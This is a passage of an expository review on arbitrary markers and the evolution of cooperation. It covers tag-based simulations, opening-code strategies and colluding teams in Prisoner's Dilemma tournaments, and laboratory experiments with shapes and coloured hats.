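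The 2001 program has an unintended bias towards higher tolerance. When Traulsen and Schuster repeated the original simulations, 50.0 per cent of the tolerance mutations raised tolerance and only 39.8 per cent lowered it, because the program reset negative values to zero. This limit forced agents with identical markers to help one another, and it also made tolerance rise gradually until each cluster was vulnerable to the next takeover.

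### Neighbours and offspring

In 2004 Axelrod, Ross Hammond and Alan Grafen presented a model in which arbitrary markers evolve together with strategies that use them as a guide to kinship. In *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, Hammond and Axelrod (2006) added competition for space and separated the effect of markers from that of living close together. Each agent has one of four colours, a rule for treating partners of its own colour and another for treating everyone else. It can therefore help everybody, only its own colour, only other colours, or nobody. The three traits mutate separately, so a single mutation can produce a mimic, which has the same colour as a group of helpers but doesn't help them.

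Agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In each period, an agent's chance of reproducing is 12 per cent, plus 3 percentage points for each time it receives help and minus 1 for each time it gives help. One agent in ten dies each period. In the local version, agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 sites, play their four neighbours and can place offspring only in an empty site next to their own. In the other version, partners are random and offspring can go anywhere. The table gives averages from ten runs.

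| Version | Agents that help their own colour or everyone | Choices to help |
|---|---|---|
| Random meetings, no markers | 5% | 5% |
| Random meetings, markers | 22% | 15% |
| Local, no markers | 74% | 75% |
| Local, markers | 89% | 74% |
| Local, no markers, cost doubled | 14% | 14% |
| Local, markers, cost doubled | 68% | 56% |

When agents met at random, markers alone did little. Fewer than a fifth of the agents evolved the bias towards their own colour that Riolo and colleagues had built into their model, compared with the quarter expected by chance. In the local version with markers, 76 per cent of agents helped only their own colour. Later papers usually call this strategy ethnocentrism, after the title of another paper Hammond and Axelrod published in the same year.

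The difference comes from what happens where two groups meet. When an empty site lies between a region of blue agents who help only blues and a region of red agents who help nobody, blue offspring are more likely to fill it, because a blue agent with two blue neighbours has a 16 per cent chance of reproducing and a red agent has 12 per cent. A blue mimic, who helps nobody, has an 18 per cent chance among the helpful blues, so at first its descendants spread fastest. But offspring have to settle beside their parent, so the mimics soon form a patch in which each has a 12 per cent chance. Helpful red, green or yellow agents at the edge can then displace them.

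Hammond and Axelrod point out that a mimic has more offspring than a cooperator in the same region but, on average, fewer grandchildren. If offspring could settle anywhere, each mimic would find new victims, and this check would disappear.

Markers were most useful when the cost of helping was high relative to the benefit. They raised the cost below which at least half the population helped from 47 to 78 per cent of the benefit. Agents also cooperated when they misjudged a partner's colour a tenth of the time, and when the grid began full of agents who helped nobody.

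Spatial structure can also restore cooperation in the 2001 model. Lee Spector and Jon Klein placed its agents on a ring and let each one deal only with its two immediate neighbours. Even when agents could refuse to help, they helped 55.8 per cent of the time, and 84.1 per cent with a lower mutation rate.

These agents, like those in most models of displayed markers, don't remember each other. *Benefits of memory for the evolution of tag-based cooperation in structured populations* describes agents who act on what they remember as well as on the partner's marker. In earlier models without markers, cooperation declined when memory became very large, and markers prevented that decline. In the standard version of the model, the network of contacts affected the leading strategy much more than memory did, but in a modified version memory mattered more.

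### Markers as a reason not to help

In the local version of Hammond and Axelrod's model, at the lower cost, markers raised the proportion of helpers from 74 to 89 per cent but left the proportion of choices to help unchanged. More agents were willing to help, but most of them now refused to help anyone of another colour.

Julián García, Matthijs van Veelen and Arne Traulsen developed this point in *Evil Green Beards* (2014). In a structured population, cooperation may thrive without any markers, and agents can then use markers to withhold it. Suppose half the population is red and half is blue, agents meet regardless of colour, and everyone helps everyone. With b = 3 and c = 1, each agent earns 2 per encounter. A red agent who stops helping blues still receives their help and averages 2.5, so its strategy spreads. Once everyone helps only their own colour, half of all encounters bring nothing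 and the average falls to 1.

*Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (McAvity, Bristow and colleagues, 2011) simulated a grid of 40,000 agents who each played eight neighbours. When the cost of cooperating was less than a quarter of the benefit, agents cooperated about 90 per cent of the time if they all had the same colour, and slightly less often if there were two or four colours. At higher costs the markers helped. With rare mutation, cooperation collapsed at a cost of about 25 per cent of the benefit if there was one colour, 40 per cent if there were two, and 50 per cent if there were four or eight.

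*Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, December 2025) looks for conditions in which agents help regardless of colour. It uses the snowdrift game, which is more favourable to cooperation than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and clearing it is worth b to each. If both dig, they share the cost c. If only one digs, that driver still earns b − c, which is more than the zero both get if neither digs. The best reply to a defector is therefore to cooperate.

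Zhang and colleagues used the same four strategies as Hammond and Axelrod, on a grid where 30 per cent of the sites stayed empty. They varied the number of colours, the cost of helping and how closely the empty sites clustered. With eight colours, a cost of about 18 per cent of the benefit and widely scattered empty sites, agents who helped everyone made up nearly 90 per cent of the population. When the empty sites formed large blocks instead, agents who helped only their own colour prevailed, as they did in every arrangement when the cost was two thirds of the benefit. At a cost of about 95 per cent of the benefit, with two colours and clustered empty sites, agents who never helped were the most common.

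Agents that help only those of the other colour are the rarest type in most models. But in some runs with two colours and a very high cost, they reached about a quarter of the population and were still present after 100,000 steps.

The favourable result for unconditional help thus requires a low cost of helping, many colours and a particular landscape, in a game where an agent does better by helping a defector than by refusing. It does not carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma without further work. Zhang and colleagues also analysed a version without space, under weak selection, in which agents who helped only their own colour were always the most common type. Agents who helped everybody outnumbered those who helped nobody only if b was more than 1.5 times c.

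### What the simulations build in

The 2001 program assumed that agents favour those who resemble them. In Hammond and Axelrod's simulations, that bias did not evolve without local interaction. McAvity and colleagues tested whether agents need to know their own colour. Each of their agents carried a list of which colours to help, and never compared a partner's colour with its own. Most still evolved to help their own colour and refuse the others, because their neighbours were mostly relatives who had inherited the same colour and the same list. A bias towards similar others can therefore evolve without being built in, as long as relatives live close together.

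Cooperation does not require accurate recognition either. When McAvity and colleagues let the ability to see colours evolve, at a cost of half the benefit, agents came to recognise a partner's colour about half the time and otherwise guessed. They cooperated 40 per cent of the time, while agents with perfect recognition hardly cooperated. In Kroumi's equations, by contrast, less accurate recognition always makes cooperation harder. The discrepancy depends partly on how agents replace one another. McAvity and colleagues obtained their result on a grid where the highest-scoring neighbour always filled a vacant site. When sites were instead filled one at a time, by neighbours chosen with probabilities proportional to their payoffs, perfect recognition produced the most cooperation.

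Inheritance receives less scrutiny. Hammond and Axelrod describe colour and strategy as unlinked because the traits mutate independently, but each offspring copies all its traits from one parent. With a mutation rate of 0.5 per cent per trait, 99 per cent of the offspring of a blue agent who helps blues are also blue and help blues. If agents learned the two traits from different individuals, the pairing would break up much faster. Alkemade and colleagues allowed recombination, and it helped cooperation, but their agents chose partners by marker and played four rounds, so the result may not hold for one-shot games on a grid.

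Markers also do not have to be inherited or copied. *Evolution of Cultural Groups and Persistent Parochialism* compares two simulated societies in which nobody can change their marker. In one, the markers belong to a single dimension, as in a caste system, and in the other they are spread over several. Most agents in both societies were strongly parochial, but cooperation was more stable in the society with several dimensions, even though its members were more tolerant. That society also had more cooperation than societies whose members changed markers quickly to escape defectors.

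In most of the models, agents can prosper only if others help them. Spector, Klein and Perry, in *Tags and the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Environments*, simulated a richer world, where flying agents controlled by evolving programs compete for moving sources of energy. An agent could give energy to others nearby, losing as much as the recipient gained, and could tell them apart by colour, which served as a marker. On average, 21.0 per cent of agents shared energy when they could see colours, against 12.1 per cent when they could not tell others apart. When agents could compare their whole programs instead, 27.3 per cent shared. Spector and colleagues suspect that colour worked less well because agents could change it during their lives. Although fewer agents shared when they could not tell others apart, sharing was more frequent in total, because those who did share gave to anyone.

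The assumption that agents interact with their neighbours is the hardest to carry over to people. Agents on a grid never move, and their offspring are placed next to them. When Hammond and Axelrod made half of all interactions random, the proportion of helpers fell from 74 to 44 per cent without markers, but only from 89 to 78 per cent with them. Zhang and colleagues cite similar work in which long-distance migration weakened the strategy of helping only one's own colour. Newcomers from outside weakened it further, but it generally remained the most common strategy.

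## Computer contests in which the opening moves are the marker

In the simulations above, agents could see a partner's colour or number before they played. In a contest between programs, a player usually has only its opponent's previous moves to go on. Programs of the same kind can then recognise one another only by an opening code, a fixed sequence of first moves that count towards their scores. Some designers have written such codes into their entries, and codes have also appeared in simulated populations where nobody designed them.

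### Shibboleth machines

Simon DeDeo and John Miller of Carnegie Mellon University evolved a population of simple decision-making machines that played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each generation, paired machines played each other many times, and successful machines passed on their strategies with occasional copying errors. DeDeo and Miller expected tit-for-tat to take over. DeDeo's Nautilus article *Is Tribalism a Natural Malfunction?* describes the outcome for general readers.

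After about 300 generations of apparently random behaviour, a single type of machine took over nearly the whole population. These machines began every match with a fixed pattern, for example cooperate, defect, defect, cooperate, defect, cooperate. If the partner made exactly the same moves, both eventually settled into permanent cooperation. If the partner deviated, the machine defected for the rest of the match, even though this lowered its own score too. An opponent that moved at random had a 1 in 64 chance of matching a six-move code. All other types, including tit-for-tat, died out. DeDeo and Miller called the codes shibboleths, after the test at the Jordan.

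Cooperation collapsed around generation 450, and the population then alternated between the two states. DeDeo attributes the collapse to copying errors that built up in the code until the machines no longer recognised one another and treated their own relatives as outsiders. In the theory of secret handshakes, by contrast, cooperation ends when a mimic plays the code and then defects. Such a mimic could easily exploit machines that cooperate permanently after the code, but the essay mentions no mimics. It also leaves unclear why selection did not remove the errors, since a lone machine with an altered opening would be at war with every other machine. Perhaps the errors accumulated in parts of the machine that had no effect while everyone played the code correctly.

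The essay omits the population size, mutation rate, payoffs and number of rounds, all of which would be needed to check any of this, and DeDeo and Miller do not seem to have published a technical paper on the simulation. The closest published work is an earlier study by Miller, *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which also evolved simple machines. It found that the outcome differed significantly depending on whether the machines received accurate reports of their opponents' moves.

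### What a three-move code is worth

Suppose a program always opens with cooperate, cooperate, defect (CCD) as its code. From then on, it cooperates if its opponent opened with the same three moves and defects otherwise. The table gives its scores over 200 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Player | Opponent | Rounds 1 to 3 | Other 197 rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCD program | CCD program | 3 + 3 + 1 | 197 × 3 | 598 |
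| CCD program | Always defect | 0 + 0 + 1 | 197 × 1 | 198 |
| Always defect | CCD program | 5 + 5 + 1 | 197 × 1 | 208 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 1 + 1 + 1 | 197 × 1 | 200 |
| CCD program | Tit-for-tat | 3 + 3 + 5 | 197 × 1 | 208 |
| Tit-for-tat | CCD program | 3 + 3 + 0 | 197 × 1 | 203 |
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 3 + 3 + 3 | 197 × 3 | 600 |

Let x be the share of CCD programs in a large population whose members meet at random. If everyone else always defects, the CCD programs score more when

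598x + 198(1 − x) > 208x + 200(1 − x),

which simplifies to 392x > 2. They spread once they make up more than 0.51 per cent of the population, or one player in 196. If everyone else plays tit-for-tat, the condition is

598x + 208(1 − x) > 203x + 600(1 − x),

or 787x > 392, and the CCD programs need 49.8 per cent.

Robson's secret handshake needed no minimum share of the population, because a player could send the signal without losing anything to outsiders. The CCD program cooperates in the first two rounds, so it loses two points in every match with a defector and must make them up in matches with copies of itself. Tit-for-tat loses only one point to a defector, so its minimum share is about half as large.

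The code is a serious handicap among tit-for-tat players. They already cooperate with one another, and the defection in the third round sets off retaliation that leaves the CCD program with 208 points instead of 600. But the same retaliation protects the code once it is common, because a lone tit-for-tat player among CCD programs scores 203 while the CCD programs score 598.

A less hostile program could avoid the feud by cooperating twice after a mismatch, whatever the opponent does, and then playing tit-for-tat. It and a tit-for-tat player would then score 599 each. Whatever its share of the population, it would trail tit-for-tat by one point per match, so it could survive for a long time by luck. But it would do nothing to keep tit-for-tat players out.

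### Programs that invade and programs that resist

The same contrast between spreading and resisting appears in the largest published comparison of this kind. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, took 164 programs from the open-source Axelrod library and tested all 13,366 pairs. Each test mixed two programs in a population of 2 to 14 players, who all played 200-round matches against one another. The simulation then copied one player, chosen with a probability proportional to its total score, and removed another at random. It repeated these steps, without mutation, until only one program was left. For each pair and population size, Knight and colleagues ran the process 1,000 times from each of three starting points: one player using a given program, half the players using it, and all but one using it.

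Several of the programs were finite-state machines, which switch between a limited number of internal states according to the opponent's moves. Knight and colleagues bred three such machines for the study, to take over populations in which they began as half the players. Two of them evolved codes. TF1 opens with CCD, cooperates if the opponent matches it, and retaliates if the opponent defects later. TF2 always opens with CD, and against its own kind it plays CDD and then cooperates. TF3 has no code. It cooperates with any willing partner and tolerates a few defections before it defects for good.

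The table shows where some of the 164 programs rank in populations of 14. A program's score as an invader is its chance of taking over the population from a single copy. Its score as a resister is its chance of taking over when all but one of the players already use it.

| Program | Origin | Opening code | Rank as invader | Rank as resister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | Designed | CD | 23 | 1 |
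| TF1 | Evolved | CCD | 46 | 2 |
| TF2 | Evolved | CDD | 30 | 3 |
| Handshake | Designed | CD | 49 | 6 |
| TF3 | Evolved | None | 16 | 13 |
| Always defect | Designed | None | 101 | 102 |

The three strategies that best resist invasion all use codes. The Collective Strategy kept out a single newcomer in 99.8 per cent of runs on average, compared with the 92.9 per cent expected by chance. The best invaders generally don't defect first. The leading one, which its designers had evolved to score well in tournaments, started from a single copy and took over the population in 21 per cent of runs, compared with the 7 per cent expected by chance.

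The calculations for the CCD program explain this division. A rare program mostly meets other kinds, so it does best if it can cooperate with them. A common program mostly meets itself, so defecting against other kinds lowers a newcomer's average score far more than its own. A code can succeed against always-defectors from very small numbers. In a population of 14, two CCD programs average 229 points per match, and the twelve defectors average 201.

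A comparison of the Collective Strategy with Handshake shows the value of continuing to check an opponent's moves after the opening. Both open with CD. If the opponent does the same, Handshake cooperates from then on whatever the opponent does, but the Collective Strategy defects for good after a single betrayal. Handshake resisted its most difficult newcomer in 51 per cent of runs, while the Collective Strategy resisted each newcomer in at least 92 per cent.

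Knight and colleagues attribute the codes to the goal of the training. Programs bred to maximise their own scores against a varied field evolved no codes, apparently because some opponents never forgive a defection. A useful code must contain at least one defection, because many programs that don't use the code also start by cooperating. Some programs react especially badly to a defection in the first round, so it is better to defect later. TF1, TF2 and the Collective Strategy all begin by cooperating.

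The study tested codes under favourable conditions. Only two programs competed at a time, and there was no mutation, so a Collective Strategy player could never have offspring that played the code and then defected. The matches also had no errors, and Knight and colleagues suspect that errors would make codes less reliable. TF3 was the only one of the three machines trained with errors, at a rate of 1 per cent, and the only one that did not evolve a code. But it also trained in a smaller population, and one machine is too few to show that errors were the reason.

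### Recognition and extortion

Codes became part of another debate in 2012, when William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies for the repeated game. Some of these can fix an opponent's long-run average score. Others are extortionate, and keep their own gain over the mutual-defection payoff at a set multiple of the opponent's gain. If the multiple is three, the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 points a round and the extortioner 3.73. Press and Dyson concluded that such strategies would dominate any opponent that evolves.

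*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) replied that extortioners do badly against each other. Two of them earn 1 point a round each, the same as two defectors. The paper's main example is a strategy that holds every opponent to an average of 2 points. It averages 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. But players of win-stay, lose-shift earn 3 from one another, and in the simulations they drove the other strategy to extinction.

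Adami and Hintze then let the strategy recognise its own kind and cooperate with it. The copies now earn 3 from each other. They earn 0.75 against always-defectors, who earn 2 against them and 1 against each other. The copies spread when their share x satisfies 3x + 0.75(1 − x) > 2x + (1 − x), which is when x exceeds 20 per cent. If the defectors can also recognise their own kind, and earn 3 from one another, the threshold rises to 69 per cent.

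Recognition accounts for the improvement because it raises the score between copies from 2 to 3. The controlling strategy itself is a disadvantage against defectors, who outscore it. Adami and Hintze expected any advantage from recognition to be short-lived, since opponents could copy the sign or evolve longer memories and recognise their own kind too.

The CCD calculation suggests that a strategy does better to cooperate with outsiders while it is rare and defect against them once it is common. In *The Art of War*, Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015) built a program that does this, which they call an information player. In its first ten rounds against a new opponent, it makes whichever move will reveal most about how the opponent responds. It bases each choice only on moves that both players have seen, so it can work out what a copy of itself would do in the opponent's place. An opponent that does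 anything else is an outsider. The sequence of moves works as an opening code, although nobody fixed it in advance.

Without errors, the first mismatch usually came within three moves. With errors, the program has to weigh how likely it is that a copy made a mistake. When 5 per cent of moves went wrong, a lone information player among 99 opponents of the hardest type could identify 97 of them as outsiders after ten rounds, while keeping a 90 per cent chance of recognising a copy. The program also uses its results to estimate how common its own kind is, and adjusts how it treats outsiders accordingly.

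Lee and colleagues tested the program in populations of 100, using the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 and an error rate of 5 per cent. A single information player took over a population of tit-for-tat players in 44 per cent of runs, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance. It took over populations of always-defectors in 5.5 per cent of runs and win-stay, lose-shift players in 2 per cent. None of the six strategies tested ever displaced it, in at least 10,000 runs each. But all six chose their moves from the previous round's result alone, so none could have learned to imitate it. Lee and colleagues accept that a successful mimic might be able to invade.

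### Teams in the 2004 and 2005 tournaments

Evolved codes help programs of the same kind cooperate. In 2004 and 2005, two conferences on computational intelligence repeated Axelrod's tournaments but let entrants submit several programs. Designers used codes instead to sacrifice most of a team so that one member would win.

The winning team in 2004 came from the University of Southampton. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes how it worked. Each team had one leader and many helpers, with one opening code for the leader and another for the helpers. After the opening moves, the players acted as follows.

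| Player | Meets leader | Meets helper | Meets outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Cooperates | Always defects | Cooperates twice, then plays tit-for-tat |
| Helper | Always cooperates | Always cooperates | Always defects |

Helpers raise the leader's score and lower those of its rivals. In each round after the opening, the leader earns 5 points against a helper, the most the game allows, while an outsider can earn no more than 1.

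The Southampton group entered four teams of 28 programs. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, gives the total number of entries as 223, which means that just over half came from Southampton. Some later sources give the total as 233. Rogers and colleagues report that the leader scored 13 per cent more than the best competitor. In Slany and Kienreich's table for the contest without errors, Southampton programs took the first three places, with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. Grim trigger came fourth with 100,611, probably because it stops cooperating after one defection, which is the best way to limit the damage from a helper.

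Slany and Kienreich, of Graz, Austria, had entered a similar team, an early version of which Slany had submitted to a contest in 1988. They called the leader the Godfather and the helpers Hitmen. They calculated that 100 more helpers would have raised the Godfather's 2004 score from 96,291 to 196,291 and its rank from sixth to first, since a helper that always cooperates gives its leader 5 points in each of 200 rounds. Under these rules, the number of helpers matters more than the quality of the leader's play. They had also submitted a team with more than 10,000 helpers, but the organisers admitted only one of those helpers.

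Their analysis also reaches the 50 per cent threshold another way. Suppose a team of m programs in a field of n cooperates internally and defects against all outsiders, while everyone else cooperates with everyone except the team. Ignoring the opening moves, a team member earns 3m + (n − m) per round over all its matches, and an outsider earns 3(n − m) + m. The team does better only if m is more than half of n. But if the team serves a leader that plays well against outsiders, the leader comes out ahead at any team size.

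In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs, and many more entrants submitted teams. In the contest without errors, representatives of different teams took three of the top four places, and Slany and Kienreich's Godfather won with the support of 20 Hitmen. In the contest with errors, the Southampton leader won again, scoring 5 per cent more than its nearest competitor. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) lists the source code of the 2004 programs as unavailable, so nobody can rerun that contest to see which programs recognised each other.

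### How long a code should be

A team that relies on a code can make two kinds of mistake. It can take an outsider for a member, or it can fail to recognise a member. Rogers and colleagues calculated how both depend on the length of the code. If the code has L moves, there are 2^L possible sequences, and the team uses two of them. Averaged over all possible choices of code, the probability of correctly identifying an outsider is

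1 − 2/2^L.

If each move goes wrong with probability γ, two members recognise each other only when both play all L moves correctly, which has probability

(1 − γ)^(2L).

Without errors, team members always recognise each other, and the only disadvantage of a longer code is that it leaves fewer rounds to help the leader. Rogers and colleagues ran simulated tournaments with one leader, up to four helpers and 18 standard opponents. The leader did best with a code of about seven moves, which identifies outsiders 98 per cent of the time. The best length did not depend on the size of the team or the field.

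When one move in ten goes wrong, two members using a seven-move code would recognise each other only 23 per cent of the time. The best length fell to about three moves, at which members would recognise each other 53 per cent of the time and a quarter of outsiders would pass as members.

Engineers face the same problem when they send messages over an unreliable line, and Rogers and colleagues borrowed their solution, the error-correcting code. The simplest version repeats each signal three times and takes the majority. If each move fails 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. More efficient codes add extra moves that depend on the whole message, so the receiver can work out which moves went wrong. The Southampton players all used the same method to turn a short codeword into a longer opening, and to turn an opponent's opening back into a codeword.

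| Code | Codeword length | Moves played | Errors it can correct | Outsiders identified | Members recognised | Leader's score relative to tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 3 | 3 | None | 75% | 53% | 1.14 |
| Hamming code | 4 | 7 | 1 | 88% | 72% | 1.18 |
| Two Hamming codes | 8 | 14 | 1 in each half | 99% | 53% | 1.16 |
| BCH code | 5 | 15 | 3 | 94% | 89% | 1.22 |

The last column comes from simulated tournaments with a team of five and an error rate of 10 per cent. A 15-move opening loses points, but the BCH code, named after its inventors, recovers the right codeword so often that it still gives the best result. The Southampton team used the Hamming code in 2004 and the BCH code in 2005. Rogers and colleagues credit error correction for their 2005 win, because the other teams did much worse with errors than without them.

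Errors make it harder for programs to recognise each other by their moves, but make recognition more useful once they achieve it. Tit-for-tat players fall into long feuds when a move goes wrong, whereas team members who have recognised each other can ignore later mistakes. In the simulated tournament, a member of a team of two almost never won when there were no errors, but did so 48 per cent of the time when the error rate was 10 per cent.

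Deliberate mimics posed little threat to the Southampton players, because each program met each opponent only once. An outsider that met a helper could learn at most the helpers' code, not the leader's, and helpers stopped cooperating with any supposed helper that defected too often. As a further precaution, Slany and Kienreich had their Godfather and Hitmen repeat the recognition procedure during the match, at intervals of 8, 15, 19 or 26 rounds. Each time, the Godfather chose the next interval at random and signalled it in two moves. Each check lowered the Godfather's score by 5 to 9 points. An outsider that happened to play the right opening could exploit a Hitman only until it failed to follow the schedule.

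### Can an organiser detect a team?

Slany and Kienreich also tested whether the organisers would notice a team whose members hid their connection. They entered some programs under the name of an invented Romanian student and put deliberate mistakes in the covering email to make it look authentic. The organisers apparently never noticed, and one of the programs came fifth in 2005.

Slany and Kienreich also found that innocent programs can easily look like colluders. One of the 2005 contests allowed only one program per entrant, and their own program came a close second. Three entries at the bottom of the table scored worse than a program that moves at random. At least two of them gave in to constant defection by the winner but did not give in to standard programs. Slany and Kienreich suspected that these entries were helpers until they saw them give in to their own program too. Both leading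 programs sometimes cooperate to end a feud, and this seems to have triggered the weakness by accident. Slany and Kienreich eventually decided that collusion was unlikely.

They then proved that no single procedure can examine any two programs and always determine correctly whether they collude. In their definition, two programs collude if, after some number i of opening moves, one defects and the other cooperates for the next j moves.

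Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Slany and Kienreich showed that a perfect test for collusion would make this possible, so no such test can exist. For any program M, one can build a player that first runs M and, only if M stops, cooperates i times and then defects j times. This player and one that always cooperates collude, in the sense defined, if and only if M stops.

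The proof depends on programs that may run for ever without making a move. An organiser can avoid that difficulty by setting a time limit, and can then find the result of a 200-round match between any two programs by playing it. For finite-state machines, even the course of an endless match can be worked out. Wolfram (2026) points out in *Games between Programs* that two such machines must eventually repeat themselves, with a period no longer than the product of their numbers of states. Two 16-state machines like TF1 have only 256 combinations of states, so 256 rounds are enough to show everything they will ever do against each other.

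Intent is hard to establish in practice. An organiser can observe that one program lets another exploit it, but not whether the designers arranged this. Slany and Kienreich acknowledge that their definition also covers a program that always defects and an unrelated program that always cooperates.

Wolfram's survey also gives some idea of how many states a program needs to recognise its own kind. It covers all 22 distinct two-state machines and all 956 three-state machines. Among two-state machines playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, grim trigger had the highest average score, and tit-for-tat ranked far down. Neither can tell its own kind from a program that always cooperates. The Collective Strategy needs four states: one for each move of the code, one for cooperation and one for defection. In a different game, in which one player tries to match the other's move, Wolfram evolved a ten-state machine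 that beat every two-state opponent. It settled into different groups of states for different opponents, which let it tell them apart without a code. It was not selected to recognise copies of itself.

### Whether a sacrificed team cooperates

When the University of Southampton announced its 2004 win, it described its method as letting programs "collude, rather than compete". Slany and Kienreich report some dispute over whether such teams were cheating, and reply that the organisers had explicitly allowed them. Whether the teams cooperated depends on what is measured.

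Compared with mutual defection, a helper gives up 1 point a round and its leader gains 4, which fits the usual definition of self-sacrificing help. But together they earn 5 points a round, while two ordinary cooperators earn 6. Outsiders lose much more, because the helpers defect against them throughout.

In the simulations with errors, the 18 standard programs averaged 2.20 points a round before Rogers and colleagues added a team. With a team of five, the leader averaged 2.57 and the helpers 2.29, while the standard programs fell to 2.04. The team's members did better than the earlier average, but the average over all 23 players fell to 2.11. Even the helpers outscored every outsider, because they gained more by cooperating reliably with one another than they lost to the leader. In contests without errors, where reciprocity works well, helpers generally score poorly.

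Other researchers had proposed contests that eliminate low scorers, hoping to remove the helpers and so the leader's advantage. These formats were moderately effective without errors. Rogers and colleagues tested them with a 10 per cent error rate and a team of five. A team member won 96 per cent of the time in the ordinary format and 94 per cent when high scorers multiplied from one tournament to the next. When the organiser repeatedly removed the program with the lowest total so far, a team member won 100 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when the organiser based each removal only on scores in the latest tournament.

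These figures count a win by any member, so they don't show that helping survives. A leader outscores its helpers, and if programs multiply according to their scores, leaders should gradually replace them. Leaders recognise and cooperate with one another, so the population could end up cooperating without anyone making a sacrifice. This conflict between leader and helper never arose in the tournaments, because the same designers wrote both and were content if either won. Rogers and colleagues left two questions for later work: whether a team would still need a leader if its members evolved, and how the members might try to exploit one another.

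## Experiments with people and arbitrary markers

The Southampton programs recognised one another because their designers had agreed on a code beforehand. People who meet in a laboratory have no agreed code, so a shape or a coloured hat can guide them only if they come to treat it as meaningful, which happens in some experiments but not in others.

### Triangles and circles

Efferson et al. (2008), in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, tested whether a marker can come to show which norm a person follows. They divided each population of ten people into two halves. In every period each player chose behaviour A or B, and the payoff depended on the partner's choice and on the half in which the two met.

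| | Both choose A | Both choose B | Choices differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 41 | 21 | 1 |
| Second half | 21 | 41 | 1 |

Nobody knew which half they were in. In each of the 80 periods, players first chose a behaviour and a shape, a triangle or a circle, which had no effect on payoffs. The computer then moved one random player from each half to the other. Everyone knew that this would happen, but not who had moved. Next, each player asked to meet either a random member of their current half or a random member with the same shape, and then they played.

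Shapes could raise the average score from 25 points to 33. This assumes that everyone picks the better behaviour for the half they were in before the move, and that partners come at random from the other four members of the half. Each half then contains four people with the right behaviour and one newcomer with the wrong one. Each of the four meets the newcomer a quarter of the time and averages 31 points, while the newcomer gets 1, so the overall average is 25. If shapes match behaviour perfectly and everyone asks for their own shape, the four always earn 41 and the newcomer still gets 1, which raises the average to 33.

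Shapes would also help players learn from a bad result. Without them, a player who gets 1 point is equally likely to have moved or to have met someone who had. If shapes are perfect markers, the player must have moved, and should change both behaviour and shape.

In one treatment players kept the shapes they had chosen. In the other, the computer gave everyone a random shape after the move, so that shapes could not come to predict behaviour. Efferson et al. measured the link between shape and behaviour by their covariance. If half the players combine A with a triangle and the other half combine B with a circle, the covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible value. In the first five periods the covariance did not differ reliably between the treatments (p = 0.68), but in the last five it was much higher where players kept their shapes (p < 0.001).

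| | Players kept their shapes | Computer randomised shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance over the 80 periods | Rose (p < 0.001) | No trend (p = 0.37) |
| Requests for a partner with the same shape | 87% in the last five periods | About 50% throughout |
| Average earnings per period | 27.5 points | 20.8 points |

The extra 6.6 points came from more frequent matching on the behaviour that paid 41. People who asked for their own shape earned about the same in both treatments during the first five periods. The request brought them more only later, so the players had created the advantage themselves.

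The players did so without seeing how shapes and behaviours were distributed in the population. Each player tended to keep both their shape and their behaviour or to change both. This tendency was strongest after a player had earned 41 points, when most repeated the same combination. In the terms of McElreath and colleagues, recombination was rare enough for the link between marker and norm to grow.

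### Taste or information

Asking for a partner with the same shape cost nothing, so the 50 per cent rate in the randomised treatment could mean either that players were indifferent or that half of them liked being paired with their own shape even when it brought no benefit. To find out which, Efferson et al. ran a second experiment in which players paid 1 point if they asked for a same-shape partner and got one. All players kept their shapes in this experiment.

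In the version otherwise closest to the original, 55 to 60 per cent of players still asked for their own shape in the later periods. In another version, matching on A or B paid 21 points in both halves, which removed the hidden difference between the halves. Everyone soon chose A, so shapes could not help predict choices. In the last version, players kept the shape they chose in the first period. Players who moved could adjust their behaviour but not their shape, and covariance between the two didn't build up. In these last two versions, only 15 to 25 per cent paid to meet their own shape in later periods.

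So most people had little interest in a meaningless shape once they had to give up a point for it. The charge also seems to have reduced requests where shapes were informative, from 87 per cent to under 60, which suggests that some requests in the first experiment were casual. As in the model of McElreath and colleagues, nobody gained by displaying a misleading marker.

### Blue and yellow hats

In 2022 Ozaita and colleagues tested their own learning model, and with it the account of McElreath and colleagues, in an online experiment with 360 volunteers. Each participant received a blue or yellow virtual hat and kept it for all 75 rounds. In each round, participants saw their partner's hat and chose one of two actions. Each gained 1 point if the actions matched and lost half a point if they didn't, but no total could fall below zero.

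Half of the 24 groups had ten members and half had twenty. In half of the groups of each size, participants met everyone equally often, and in the rest they met someone with their own hat 75 per cent of the time. Ozaita and colleagues preregistered the prediction that participants would come to choose their action according to their partner's hat. They also predicted that more frequent meetings between people with the same hat would speed this up.

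Nearly every group instead settled on the same action for everybody. During the first 40 rounds, only a couple of groups, both with twenty members, clearly treated the two hats differently. In some others, players with blue and yellow hats seem to have started moving towards different actions before one action took over. Neither group size nor preferential matching had a consistent effect.

Participants rated matching above failing to match in 92 per cent of 2,448 answers about how they felt about the outcomes. Outside the game, they had to estimate the number of dots in a picture and saw one answer from someone in a blue hat and one from someone in a yellow hat. They showed no reliable preference for the answer from the person wearing their own colour (p = 0.19).

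### What the learning model adds

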